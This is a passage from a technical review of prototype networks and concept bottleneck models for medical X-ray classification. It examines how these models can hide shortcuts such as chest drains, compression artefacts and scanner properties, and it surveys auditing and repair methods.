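The experiment used photographs that the model classified correctly and prototypes that matched them sensibly, such as a stored head that matched the bird's head. An optimisation procedure then changed each pixel by at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, too little for a person to see. Afterwards the head prototype matched the bird's stomach, but the model still gave the right species. On 200 test photographs, the procedure could move at least one of the five strongest prototypes in 99.5 per cent of cases with one network and 93 per cent with another. Noise of this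 kind does not arise by accident, so the experiment shows that the display can fail, but not how often it does in practice.

The team's other experiment is closer to what happens in hospitals. They applied strong JPEG compression, which discards fine image detail, to the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left the other 100 species unchanged. Compression became a shortcut, as a hospital's file format might be in a pneumonia archive. Three models scored 80 to 82 per cent on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45 to 50 per cent on the original photographs. The uncompressed species had identical images in both tests, so the whole loss came from the other 100 species, where accuracy must have dropped by about twice as much, some 63 to 72 points.

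On compressed photographs, the matches agreed with what a person would expect, so an auditor with only the displayed crops would have thought the model recognised birds by their parts. When the team removed the compression, the scores of the top prototypes fell sharply, although the two versions of each photograph looked almost the same. The ranking of the prototypes also changed, so the drop was not uniform.

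Adding random compression to the training images largely solved the problem. Accuracy was between 74 and 78 per cent on both kinds of test photograph, and the prototype scores became more stable, though not completely so. But developers can apply this remedy only if they think of compression. Training the models on deliberately perturbed images, the usual defence against invisible noise, cut the success rate of the head-to-stomach procedure to 34 and 27 per cent but lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

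*Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in a network for handwritten digits, which draws its prototypes with a decoder instead of cropping them from training images. In an experiment designed to show this, the drawings looked like a 0 while the network's internal reasoning fitted a 1 better. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) showed in *Birds look like cars* that people with access to a model can also deliberately alter its prototypes to look innocuous.

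### A box smaller than the area behind the score

Each cell in ProtoPNet's 7-by-7 grid corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square of the image, but pixels outside that square can also affect the cell. Each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring positions, so the area that can influence a cell grows with every layer, and in a deep network it can cover the whole image. The drawing step enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the image and draws a box around the peak. The box can therefore leave out pixels that affected the peak.

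On a chest X-ray, a prototype with a box in the middle of the lung could therefore get its score from a drain several centimetres away or a marker near the border. Training does not prevent this, because a matching cell lowers the cluster term equally whether it is over the drain or beside it.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much prototypes depend on pixels outside their displayed boxes. For each bird photograph, they took the strongest prototype, drew the usual box and searched for pixel changes outside the box that would lower the prototype's score. If the box contained everything the prototype used, no such change could lower the score. They recorded how far the box moved, what fraction of the score disappeared, how many prototypes from other classes overtook the original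 one and how much accuracy the model lost. In one illustration, the score fell by 75 per cent although every pixel inside the box stayed the same.

Researchers compared ProtoPNet with three models derived from it. ProtoPNet did worst on every measure except the movement of the box. TesNet was the most stable. It scores a patch by projecting it onto the prototype instead of measuring the distance between them. The researchers removed TesNet's special training terms and found little change, so they suspect that the scoring method makes the difference.

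These are worst-case figures, because the search looks for the most damaging changes. They come from bird images, with a further check on cars. They show that pixels outside the box can matter a great deal, but not how often a prototype in an X-ray model depends on them. The evidence for medical images is more general. *This looks like what?* cites work in which prototype models struggled to capture the relevant region, had many irrelevant prototypes, and showed a mismatch between the picture and the displayed parts.

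### Tracing a score back to its pixels

The more exact maps in the pneumonia experiment came from prototypical relevance propagation, which Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2023) introduced in *This looks More Like that*. The method assigns a prototype's entire similarity score to the best-matching grid cell. It then divides the score among the 128 numbers that describe the cell, giving the largest shares to those closest to the prototype's corresponding numbers. From there it works backwards through the network, passing the score at each layer to the inputs according to how much they contributed. The resulting map shows the relevance of individual pixels and takes 0.71 seconds per image to compute.

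To compare these maps with ProtoPNet's own, the team planted a shortcut in photographs of American traffic signs by adding a yellow square, like a sticky note, to stop signs in the training data. They then looked through the ten prototypes for stop signs, removed the ones that seemed to show the square and refitted the final weights of the rest. One model trained with the square on every stop sign, and another with it on half. For a third, 15 per cent of the stop signs carried both the square and a false "speed limit" label, so the suspect prototype belonged to the speed-limit class.

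| Training data | Test stop signs | Correct at first (%) | After removing suspect prototypes (%) | After refitting the weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on all stop signs | With square | 100 | 21.6 | 88.8 |
| | Without square | 6.5 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Square on half | With square | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Without square | 94.6 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| Square with false label on 15% | With square | 1.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
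| | Without square | 96.0 | 96.0 | 95.6 |

The first model relied almost entirely on the square, yet none of its ten prototypes clearly displayed it. Two seemed to cover part of it. Removing them appeared to work, since accuracy on signs with the square fell to 21.6 per cent. But refitting the weights brought that accuracy back to 88.8 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary stop signs stayed at 38.2 per cent, so the other eight prototypes must also have carried information about the square. In the model with false labels, the display pointed to a single prototype, and removing it hardly helped.

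The results for the second model are weaker evidence than Gautam and colleagues suggest. The model recognised 94.6 per cent of stop signs that lacked the square, so its perfect score after the removal could have come from legitimate features. The pixel maps are more informative because they marked the square for all ten prototypes, seven of them strongly, whereas ProtoPNet's own heatmaps were spread over the surrounding area.

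The researchers who disabled the coloured-patch prototypes in the skin-lesion model did not refit its weights afterwards, and refitting is the step that brought the yellow square back. Their repair may well be sound, since PIP-Net is designed with more emphasis on keeping different cues in different prototypes and they did not have to find the patch prototypes by eye. Still, an auditor who wants to know whether a shortcut is gone should refit the weights and test again.

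To test how reliable the pixel maps are, Gautam and colleagues started with a random image and added the pixels of a real stop sign in the order of relevance that each map gave. The prototype's score rose faster with their maps than with ProtoPNet's, both with and without the square. In the pneumonia experiment the advantage was smaller, and it reversed in one condition. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations also applies to their method. The strongest evidence that the square had spread through the prototypes comes from removing prototypes and retesting the model, which doesn't require a map.

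### Shortcuts without a location

A pixel map can only help expose shortcuts that occupy particular pixels. X-ray machines may produce images with different contrast and sharpness because of their hardware, the manufacturer's processing or the technician's settings. If one machine served most of the sick patients, a classifier can use the overall look of the image to predict disease.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, measured how strongly contrast and sharpness predicted the label in collections of COVID-19 X-rays. They split 46,894 normal chest X-rays at random, altered the contrast of one half, and trained a detector to separate the halves. Since none of the patients had a disease, the detector could learn only the alteration. They trained a second detector for sharpness in the same way. If either detector can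 also separate COVID-19 patients from other patients in a collection, then the property it detects predicts the diagnosis there.

The detectors had AUCs of 0.47 to 0.56, close to chance, on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals in the same months. On COVIDx, a public collection, the AUC was 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness. A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on COVIDx test images and 0.57 to 0.61 on three other collections. A classifier trained on the Henry Ford images had an AUC of 0.78 on Henry Ford images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. COVIDx may contain other shortcuts, so contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole drop in the COVIDx classifier's AUC.

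The contrast detector also separated real X-rays from synthetic ones that look convincing to people. Its AUC was 0.05, which is as informative as 0.95 because reversing the detector's ranking would give that score. A developer who added synthetic images of a rare diagnosis to the training data could therefore introduce a shortcut that no one would notice by looking at the images.

The prototype crops would show only ordinary anatomy, as with any cue that fills the whole image. An auditor might still suspect a shortcut if a prototype's closest training patches have no anatomy in common, or if they all come from one hospital or machine. Checking where the patches come from requires scan records as well as images.

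Hoffmann and colleagues' compression experiment suggests that a better check is to change the suspected property in a set of images and see whether the scores change. Like the marker swap and the pasted patches, it works equally well on a black-box model.

### Mixed prototypes and models that learn none

Even a correctly placed box can mislead when its prototype combines two features, as the cast prototype in the ankle model did. If a pneumothorax prototype responds to both a drain and the edge of the lung, its similarity score does not show which one matched. An auditor might approve the prototype after noticing only the lung edge, or remove it after noticing only the drain and lose real evidence of disease.

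Researchers measure a prototype's purity as the fraction of its patches that overlap the same labelled part of an object. This works for bird photographs, in which people have labelled the beaks and wings, but few X-ray archives have equivalent labels for tubes, ribs and lung edges.

Some models fail at an earlier stage, as ProtoPNet and PIP-Net did when Wienholt and colleagues trained them on 14 chest X-ray labels. ProtoPNet's AUC did not exceed 0.525 for any label. For 13 of the 14 labels, the best cut-off was zero, so the model classified nearly every patient as positive.

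Besides the conflict between labels that occur together, Wienholt and colleagues suggest several causes, none of which they tested:

- ProtoPNet keeps only the best match for each prototype. That suits a bird's beak but not an enlarged heart, which a radiologist judges from the proportions of the whole chest. Prototypes may settle instead on things that appear in almost every image, such as ribs or printed text.
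- Every label gets the same number of prototypes, however rare it is, and those for rare labels may end up on background.
- PIP-Net repeatedly pushes small weights to zero. A label may lose its connections to all the prototypes before it has learned to use any.

This failure matters to an auditor because a ProtoPNet that performs at chance can still display ordinary-looking crops of ribs and lungs. Projection replaces every prototype with a feature from a real training image, whether or not the model has learned anything. Two of the yellow-square prototypes in Gautam and colleagues' second model responded strongly even to random noise. The crops are worth reading only after tests show that the model can do the task.

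Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, adapted ProtoPNet for images with several labels by averaging the cluster and separation terms over all of an image's labels. As written, their separation term still pushes an image's patches away from the prototypes of its other labels, so the same conflict would remain for a region that supports both an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs. Better training may still solve this problem.

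### Attempts to correct the display

The most direct remedy for misplaced boxes is to change how the model is trained. Sacha and colleagues pass each image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the prototype's active region masked, and penalise any difference between the two similarity maps. If a prototype has its box on the lung but takes its score from a drain, the mask removes the drain, the score falls and the model is penalised. They also cover random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. Together, the two measures reduced misalignment in all four models, most in ProtoPNet. The second pass lengthened training by about 40 per cent. The method would not stop a model from learning to rely on the drain, but it should make the drain more likely to appear in the crop.

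Another approach is to limit how much of the image can affect each part. ProtoPNet and TesNet both did better in Sacha and colleagues' test when they used VGG16, an older network whose cells draw on a smaller area. Wienholt and colleagues' model goes furthest. It divides the image into separate squares, and nothing outside a square can affect that square's score. For the label "support devices", which covers tubes and similar equipment, the strongest point of the model's unscaled map lay on a device in 67 per cent of the images. The figure was 27 per cent for Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, on a conventional network, and 93 per cent for a radiologist.

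Smaller squares lowered the model's AUC for pneumonia, from 0.906 with squares 256 pixels wide to 0.815 with squares 64 pixels wide, although the average over all labels hardly changed. Some diagnoses also depend on signs in distant parts of the chest, which the model cannot combine across separate squares. The processing inside each square remains a black box, so when a square contains both a drain and the edge of the lung, an auditor cannot tell which one the model used, as with a mixed prototype.

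A simpler aid is to show several patches for each prototype. Chen and colleagues reported that the patches closest to a ProtoPNet prototype generally share one recognisable concept, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. This could work well for a chest drain, because an auditor who sees ten patients with different ribs and lungs but always a tube can easily identify the tube as the common factor. The method fails when the patches have more than one thing in common. In the compression experiment, the closest patches for a compressed species would tend to share both the bird's markings and the compression, but only the markings are visible. *This looks like what?* notes more broadly that users given extra examples must still infer the concept for themselves. It also describes a model that separates colour from the other features, which helps with birds but not with grey X-rays.

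PIP-Net aims for purer prototypes. Nauta and colleagues argue that similarity in earlier models differs from human similarity because those models shaped prototypes only by class, so PIP-Net first trains its prototypes without labels. Purer prototypes make a shortcut easier to name, but they don't make the model less likely to learn one, since a prototype that responds only to chest drains is perfectly pure.

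There is little independent evidence on these remedies. *This looks like what?* reviews 53 papers, of which 45 present or apply methods and only three are analyses, and it lists the lack of standard evaluation among the field's open problems. Schlinge and colleagues have begun to address this lack with a library of 22 measures, which they applied to ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and a third model, ProtoPool. They display prototypes with prototypical relevance propagation instead of ProtoPNet's boxes, and one of their tests changes the backgrounds between training and testing to see whether the prototypes stay on the object. All four of their image collections show birds, other animals or cars, so the measures have not yet been tested on X-rays that contain a drain.

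## Concept bottleneck models: shortcuts on the concept list and off it

Prototype models show an auditor pictures to interpret, whereas concept bottleneck models (CBMs) use a list of concepts that developers name in advance, such as "bone spur" or "lung opacity". A CBM scores each image on every concept and computes the diagnosis from those scores alone, so an auditor can read the named findings and their weights. How much this helps the auditor find a shortcut depends largely on whether the shortcut is on the list.

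### From image to concepts to diagnosis

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived an older design and applied it to modern networks. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), an image network g turns an image x into k concept scores, ĉ = g(x). A second function f, usually small and often linear, turns those scores into a prediction, ŷ = f(ĉ). Since f never receives the image, the image can influence the prediction only through the k scores.

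Training requires images with labels for the concepts as well as for the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels from images, and f learns to predict the diagnosis from the true concept labels. f receives g's imperfect scores only once the model is in use.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from the scores that g produces.
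- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising the diagnosis error plus λ times the concept error.

In joint training, λ sets the weight given to the concept error. With λ near zero, the model is an ordinary black box with concept names attached to k of its internal numbers. With a very large λ, joint training approaches sequential training. Joint training also adjusts g to reduce the diagnosis error, so a concept score can come to reflect anything in the image that predicts the diagnosis, including a shortcut such as a chest drain.

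The bottleneck caused little loss of accuracy in the first tests. One test used 36,369 knee X-rays that radiologists had graded for osteoarthritis and for ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. The joint and sequential models had an average error of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, against 0.44 for a standard network. In a test on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes, the joint model misclassified 19.9 per cent, against 17.5 per cent for the standard network and about 24 per cent for the other two CBMs.

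The design also lets a person correct a score and see the prediction change. Replacing two of the knee scores with the radiologists' values lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In a joint model with λ set to 0.01, however, inserting the true values made the predictions slightly worse. In that model, f had learned to use the scores as something other than the concepts they were named after.

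Few X-ray archives have concept labels, so many newer models don't use them. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked GPT-4 which visual attributes help identify a given disease on a chest X-ray. They used BioViL, a model trained on medical images and text, to score how closely each X-ray matched each attribute, and trained a single linear layer on the scores.

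Other versions widen the bottleneck. A concept embedding model represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number, and a hybrid model adds a residual channel of unnamed numbers beside the named concepts. Both can recover accuracy lost by using a short concept list, but they also let information from the image affect the diagnosis in a form that an auditor cannot interpret.

### When the cue is on the list

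Suppose a pneumothorax model has three concepts, one of which is "support device". Its label predictor, f, multiplies each concept score by a weight, adds the results to a baseline of −3.0 and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function. The numbers below are invented. The treated patient has a drain and a mostly re-expanded lung, while the emergency patient has a small pneumothorax and no drain.

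| Concept | Weight | Treated patient: score | Points | Emergency patient: score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support device | 3.5 | 0.95 | 3.3 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Lung lucency (a dark area without lung markings) | 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| Visible lung edge | 3.0 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| Baseline | | | −3.0 | | −3.0 |
| Total | | | 1.3 | | −1.1 |

The model gives the treated patient a 78 per cent probability of pneumothorax and the emergency patient 25 per cent. An auditor can see the problem before the model scores anyone, because its largest weight is on a piece of hospital equipment. Setting the treated patient's device score to zero lowers the probability to 11 per cent, which confirms that the model relies on the device. Finding the shortcut this way is easier than working out what a set of image crops has in common. A developer could then delete the concept and retrain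 the model.

All of this depends on "support device" being on the concept list, and the people who write such lists are usually thinking about disease. Yan and colleagues asked GPT-4 for attributes that help to recognise a disease, and a chest drain would be a poor answer. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) used 11 concepts that a radiologist had refined. None of them describes a drain or any other device, although the model has to diagnose pneumothorax, among other conditions.

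Some archives happen to include a label that covers the shortcut. CheXpert's 14 labels include "support devices", so a team that used those labels as concepts might detect a pneumothorax model's reliance on chest drains. But the label also covers pacemakers and feeding tubes, which have little to do with pneumothorax, so its weight would understate that reliance.

Splitting the test set by a suspected cue can already reveal a black box's reliance on it, so a concept bottleneck is most useful when its concept list includes general items, such as devices, text and markers, that nobody has a specific reason to suspect. These items are easy to add if labels for them exist, but a list of only clinical findings cannot provide this check.

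*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested how leaving concepts off the list affects accuracy when the true rule is known. Its models sorted drawings of robots into two invented types according to body parts. One concept list named only the six foot shapes that appeared in training, while the test images contained ten. Even after the researchers corrected every concept score to its true value, the CBM correctly classified 77 per cent of the robots with unlisted feet, against 92 per cent of the others. With a complete list, the figures were 91 and 93 per cent. The missing concepts here were real evidence rather than a shortcut, but the same limitation applies to shortcuts, because a person can't inspect or correct a concept that isn't on the list.

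### When the cue is off the list

If we take "support device" off the list and retrain the model, the drain is still in the images and g still processes it. Suppose the new model has a baseline of −3.0 and weights of 5.0 for lung lucency and 2.0 for a visible lung edge.

The treated patient's lung alone would give a lucency score of 0.20, but the drain raises it to 0.85. The total is 4.25 + 0.30 − 3.0 = 1.55, a probability of 82 per cent. The displayed explanation gives lung lucency as the main reason for the diagnosis, which is sound radiology, and the patient does have a pneumothorax. Erasing the drain from the image without changing the lung would lower the probability to 15 per cent.

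The emergency patient has no drain, scores 0.25 for lucency and 0.30 for the lung edge, and gets a probability of 24 per cent. An auditor looking into this error would conclude that the model had missed a faint sign, as human readers do, and would see nothing on the screen connecting the two patients.

Even a faultless training procedure can produce a lucency score like this. Suppose 10 per cent of the images are labelled "lung lucency", and drains appear in 80 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest. A detector that reported only whether a drain was present would agree with the concept label on 96.2 per cent of images and have an AUC of 0.89. The detector that Rafferty and colleagues trained for the similar concept "absent lung markings" had an AUC of 0.76, so a drain detector in its place would look like an improvement.

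Concept accuracy, the usual check on a CBM, has the same weakness as the overall AUC. Koh and colleagues warned in a footnote that a model with spurious correlations can still have high concept accuracy if the validation set is skewed.

This failure is harder to check than a misplaced prototype box, because a box over healthy lung at least shows the auditor which patch of the image to question. The label "lucency" gives only a conclusion, so the auditor has to go back to the X-ray and judge the lung independently.

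### Leakage and locality

Concept leakage means that a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named after. Locality means that the score depends only on the part of the image that shows the concept. A lucency score that responds to a drain leaks and is not local. A score that depends only on the lung might still leak, for example if f learned that 0.71 and 0.74 tend to go with different diagnoses although both mean "probably lucent".

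Researchers found both problems within about a year of Koh and colleagues' paper. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) summarises that early work. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that graded concept scores can encode information about the diagnosis that yes-or-no concepts would not. That year, Margeloiu and colleagues reported that joint training pushes such information into the scores. They also published heatmaps in which the model's predictions of concepts such as wing pattern or leg colour drew on the whole bird.

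Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) measured the locality problem in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* They began with drawings of triangles and squares in which the shape at one position gave no information about the shape at another, so using the wrong part of the image could not help a model. Every model learned the task perfectly. Yet changes outside a concept's own region, chosen to do the most damage, could move the concept's score by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks.

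Those are worst cases, like the searches that moved ProtoPNet's bird heads. The team also ran a milder test on real photographs, blacking out either the body part that a concept describes or an unrelated part and recording how far the concept's score moved. In a standard CBM trained on birds, the score moved by 0.113 for the relevant part and 0.107 for the unrelated one. In a model with machine-written concepts, the figures were 0.053 and 0.052. A bird with its tail hidden still received the same prediction for tail colour, presumably because the rest of the bird indicated the colour. The standard model did somewhat better on photographs of everyday objects, where the score moved by 0.144 for the relevant part and 0.095 for the unrelated one.

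Raman and colleagues also proved that when a concept correlates strongly with enough others, a detector can predict it accurately from those others alone. In their experiments, models trained on a wider variety of concept combinations were less prone to this. A chest X-ray archive with that variety would include many patients with a chest drain and fully expanded lungs, and many with a collapsed lung and no drain. Hospitals have plenty of the first group but few of the second, because doctors treat collapsed lungs.

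#### The 2026 audit of bird models

Saralajew and colleagues used the same bird photographs, the standard test for CBMs, to estimate how accurate a model could be if it identified species only from its concepts. They trained classifiers on the concept labels that human annotators had given each photograph, with no access to the image. The best classifier identified 37.5 per cent of the birds, while the reported accuracy of published CBMs is above 70 per cent.

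The gap does not prove cheating, because a single online worker labelled each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and a network may pick up degrees of evidence that a yes-or-no label discards. The team therefore treated 37 per cent as a rough reference point and looked for the source of the rest. They trained models whose scores could depend only on smaller and smaller patches of the photograph, then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the frozen scores.

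| Area each concept score can draw on | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8 | 72 |
| Patches of 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4 | 43 |
| Patches of 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32 |
| Patches of 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2 | 16 |

Limiting the area to 33 pixels removed most of the excess and lowered concept accuracy by about five points. Some of that lost accuracy may have been legitimate, since a pattern or shape can extend beyond a small patch, and the networks differ in more than the area they cover. Joint training allows concepts to drift, and adding it to the 33-pixel model raised species accuracy from 43 to 55 per cent but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6 per cent.

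Even with small patches, scores often came from the wrong place. The strongest patch lay near the correct spot for 80 per cent of head concepts but only 18 per cent of body concepts. Concepts for the body, wings and tail often took their scores from the head. This happened because researchers usually give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, including labels for features that a particular photograph does not show, and the head is the best clue to the species. With separate labels for each photograph, the figures were 59 per cent for head concepts and 46 per cent for body concepts.

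Medical concept labels can have a similar weakness. Rafferty and colleagues used lists of phrases to extract both the concepts and the diagnoses from the same radiology reports, so a finding's label depends on what the radiologist chose to write once the diagnosis was clear. If reports tend to mention a finding for certain kinds of patient, g can learn to recognise those kinds of patient.

The audit also covered a concept embedding model. Blurring the body part that a concept describes lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.034 out of 1, hardly more than blurring a random area did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4 per cent of cases, and an auditor watching the concept scores would have seen almost no sign of it.

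#### A quick test, and what it misses

Skirzyński and colleagues demonstrated a simple test for leakage. When another model, rather than people, had supplied the concept labels for the robots, correcting all of a CBM's concept scores lowered its accuracy from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent. Rounding the original scores to yes or no lowered accuracy by a similar amount without changing any of the model's answers about the concepts, so f must have been using the information in the decimals. With the true concepts and human-quality labels, correcting the scores raised accuracy from 84.5 to 92.0 per cent.

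Any auditor can round a model's concept scores and retest it, but this would not catch the shortcut in the invented pneumothorax model. The drain raises the lucency score from 0.20 to 0.85, which rounds to "yes", so the model still diagnoses pneumothorax in the treated patient. Rounding removes information hidden in the decimals but does not correct a concept score that is wrong. To find that error, an auditor has to hide the drain and see whether the lucency score changes, as Raman and colleagues did with birds' tails.

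Most of this evidence concerns animals. Skirzyński and colleagues counted the datasets in 123 papers on concept models published since 2020, and found that 72 used the bird photographs and seven used CheXpert. Birds of one species share nearly all their features, which makes it unusually easy to guess a hidden wing from a visible head. The problem may be smaller or larger in chest X-rays, but drains and pneumothorax are associated strongly enough that a model could learn to infer one from the other in the same way.

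### Shortcuts that bottlenecks resisted

CBMs are sometimes less affected by a shortcut than a standard network is. Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In training, every species had its own type of scene, so that all robins might appear against the sky. In testing, they reassigned the scenes. The standard network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the birds, and the three CBMs misclassified between 48.2 and 49.6 per cent.

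Koh and colleagues attributed the advantage to species sharing concepts. Red wings occur in several species and so against several backgrounds, which means the background predicts "red wing" less well than it predicts the species. The protection was partial, as even the CBMs made errors about twice as often as on the ordinary photographs. Koh and colleagues did not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to give any protection.

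Their explanation also suggests that the protection should be weakest when a concept occurs almost entirely in one class, as absent lung markings do in a model with two classes, pneumothorax and no pneumothorax. The drain then predicts the concept about as well as it predicts the diagnosis, and the images lack the varied backgrounds that would weaken the correlation.

Yan and colleagues tested the idea on chest X-ray datasets they built to be misleading. In one, the training set contained men with atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and women with pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and the test set reversed the pairing. In another, the normal training X-rays came from patients aged 16 or under and the abnormal ones from patients aged 70 or over, and the test set again reversed the pairing. The table compares a classifier on BioViL's raw image features with one on BioViL's concept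 scores.

| Misleading cue in training | Image features: correct (%) | Concept scores: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| Age, in all patients | 9.4 | 50.7 |
| Age, in 90 per cent of patients | 13.7 | 53.4 |
| Hospital and other differences (COVID-19 or other pneumonia) | 51.1 | 62.4 |

The gains are large, but 50.7 per cent is close to chance on a task with two answers. The classifier on image features had learned to tell children from old people, so it was wrong about nine times in ten. The concept model mostly avoided this shortcut but did not learn to tell normal from abnormal. Its accuracy also depended on the wording of the concept list. In the same test, it was 44.8 per cent with descriptions written by radiologists and 38.5 per cent with concepts that GPT-4 drew from real reports. If the two classes were about equal in size, results below 50 per cent mean that age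 still had some influence.

Part of the protection probably came from training BioViL beforehand, so that the misleading images could affect only the weights in the final layer. In two rival CBMs, those images could affect more of the model. One learned a new mapping from image features to concepts and scored 32.9 per cent in the age test. The other added a residual channel and scored 13.7 per cent, little better than the raw features.

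The model was usefully resistant to the age shortcut, but an auditor could not have seen the shortcut in its concept scores. Every concept on the list was clinical and age was not included, so any remaining influence of age would have appeared as a change in some finding's score.

#### Unnamed features and their price

Lists are rarely complete, and a strict CBM loses accuracy when they are not. In 2022, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, tried to recover that accuracy without letting shortcuts back in. Their more flexible method first trains a CBM and then trains a second network, r, on the errors that remain:

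ŷ = f(ĉ) + r(x)

The model first uses the listed concepts to explain the diagnosis, so r learns nothing from a shortcut that carries no information beyond them. The team proved this for linear models, even when the shortcut and the listed concepts always occur together in training. In that case, a standard model cannot separate the two and divides the weight between them.

The proof requires that the shortcut be independent of the useful evidence missing from the list. If they are correlated, r can use the shortcut as a stand-in for that evidence. Suppose the list leaves out a faint lung edge. Drains and lung edges both accompany pneumothorax, so r can reduce its error by detecting the drain. The auditor would see the named concepts but not the drain's effect, which would be in the unnamed part.

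To address this, Wang and colleagues designed a second method that penalises weights on unnamed features more heavily than weights on concepts. They tested both methods on bird photographs with a planted shortcut, the amount of noise in the image. Without the noise, a standard network's accuracy fell from 75.7 to 55.8 per cent, while the flexible model stayed at about 76 per cent and the penalised model at about 75. A strict CBM also held steady, but at about 72 per cent. They had trained the concept detectors on images without the shortcut, which favoured all the concept models.

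Their chest X-ray experiment was harder. They removed patients from a large archive until being male was correlated with pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), then tested on groups where the correlation was weaker or reversed. Every method's performance changed substantially when the correlation reversed. The penalised model did best across the range. The flexible model did worse, which fits the theoretical weakness but does not show that the weakness was the cause. The "concepts" were also 2,048 unnamed features from a network trained to recognise enlarged hearts, so the experiment tested robustness, not whether an auditor could find a shortcut by reading the concepts.

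Both methods assume that the shortcut does not affect the concept scores. Wang and colleagues point out that if it does, even a model that uses only concepts may depend on the shortcut indirectly, and that nobody can check the assumption without knowing the shortcut. The lucency score that rises when a drain is present violates this assumption.

### Constraints drawn by a radiologist

Rafferty and colleagues address a different weakness, the link between concepts and diagnoses. An ordinary CBM learns whatever weights fit the data, so it might treat a finding as evidence for a disease that does not cause it. Their model instead starts from a table in which a radiologist rated the link between each of the 11 concepts and each of the six diagnostic labels as strong, weak or absent. For example, absent lung markings have a strong link to pneumothorax.

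The model runs from disease to finding, as the biology does. The probability that finding k appears, given the diseases a patient has, is

P(finding k) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

where b is the chance of the finding without any of the diseases, and each s is the strength of the link from one of the patient's diseases to the finding. Training adjusts the strengths but cannot create a link that the radiologist ruled out. To make a diagnosis, the model applies Bayes' rule to every combination of diseases and finds which combinations best account for the concept scores.

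The team trained and tested the model on 40,083 chest X-rays with their reports. It reached an average AUC of 0.797, against 0.736 for a CBM with a decision tree in place of the causal part and 0.683 for a standard network. A version that learned all its links from the data reached 0.763, but some of those links were strange, such as one of strength 0.463 from pneumothorax to the concept "unremarkable", which is meant for normal X-rays. This may be because a radiologist can describe a patient's heart as unremarkable in the same report as a pneumothorax.

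That link is a shortcut of a kind, and anyone reading the table of strengths would notice it. The radiologist's constraints remove it in advance, but they don't correct a wrong concept score. With a link strength of 0.73, about the average that the trained model gave to strong links, and a hypothetical b of 0.02, absent lung markings have a probability of 0.735 in a patient with pneumothorax and 0.02 in a patient without any of the diseases. If the model treats the finding as certain, it multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by about 37, which raises a prior probability of 5 per cent to 66 per cent. If a drain sets off the absent-markings detector, the model multiplies the odds by the same amount, through a link that a radiologist has approved.

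Rafferty and colleagues did not test for shortcuts or try the model at another hospital, which they plan to do. They used only X-rays taken from back to front, the standard view for patients who can stand. This probably excluded most bedside images, along with some of the portable-scanner cues that earlier models picked up.

Expert constraints can also be wrong without much effect on training accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues forced the weight of one robot feature, knees, to be zero or positive when its true weight was negative. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0 to 91.5 per cent, so the constraint would have passed a routine check. But the model could no longer use the feature that most needed human correction, and correcting every concept raised accuracy by only one or two points instead of about eight.

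### Whether leakage can be harmless

Some researchers no longer regard leakage as a fault in itself. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of the locality study, argued in 2026 that a model with an incomplete concept list may need extra information to be accurate, and that this information is benign if people can still correct the concepts usefully. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, set out his two conditions and examined whether they are enough.

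The first condition, sufficiency, says that the unnamed part of the model, Z, should hold all the information about the diagnosis Y that the image X contains beyond the true concepts C:

I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Here I(Y; Z | C) measures how much information Z adds about Y once C is known. The second condition, localisation, requires information about a named concept to stay in that concept's score and not spread into Z.

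Verghese and colleagues proved that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions and still perform much worse when someone corrects a concept, because f learns to use the concept scores and Z together. Correcting a score without changing Z gives f a combination that may never have appeared in training, which can make its prediction less accurate. They propose adding a training penalty for any correction that raises the error, which substantially reduced the harm in their experiments.

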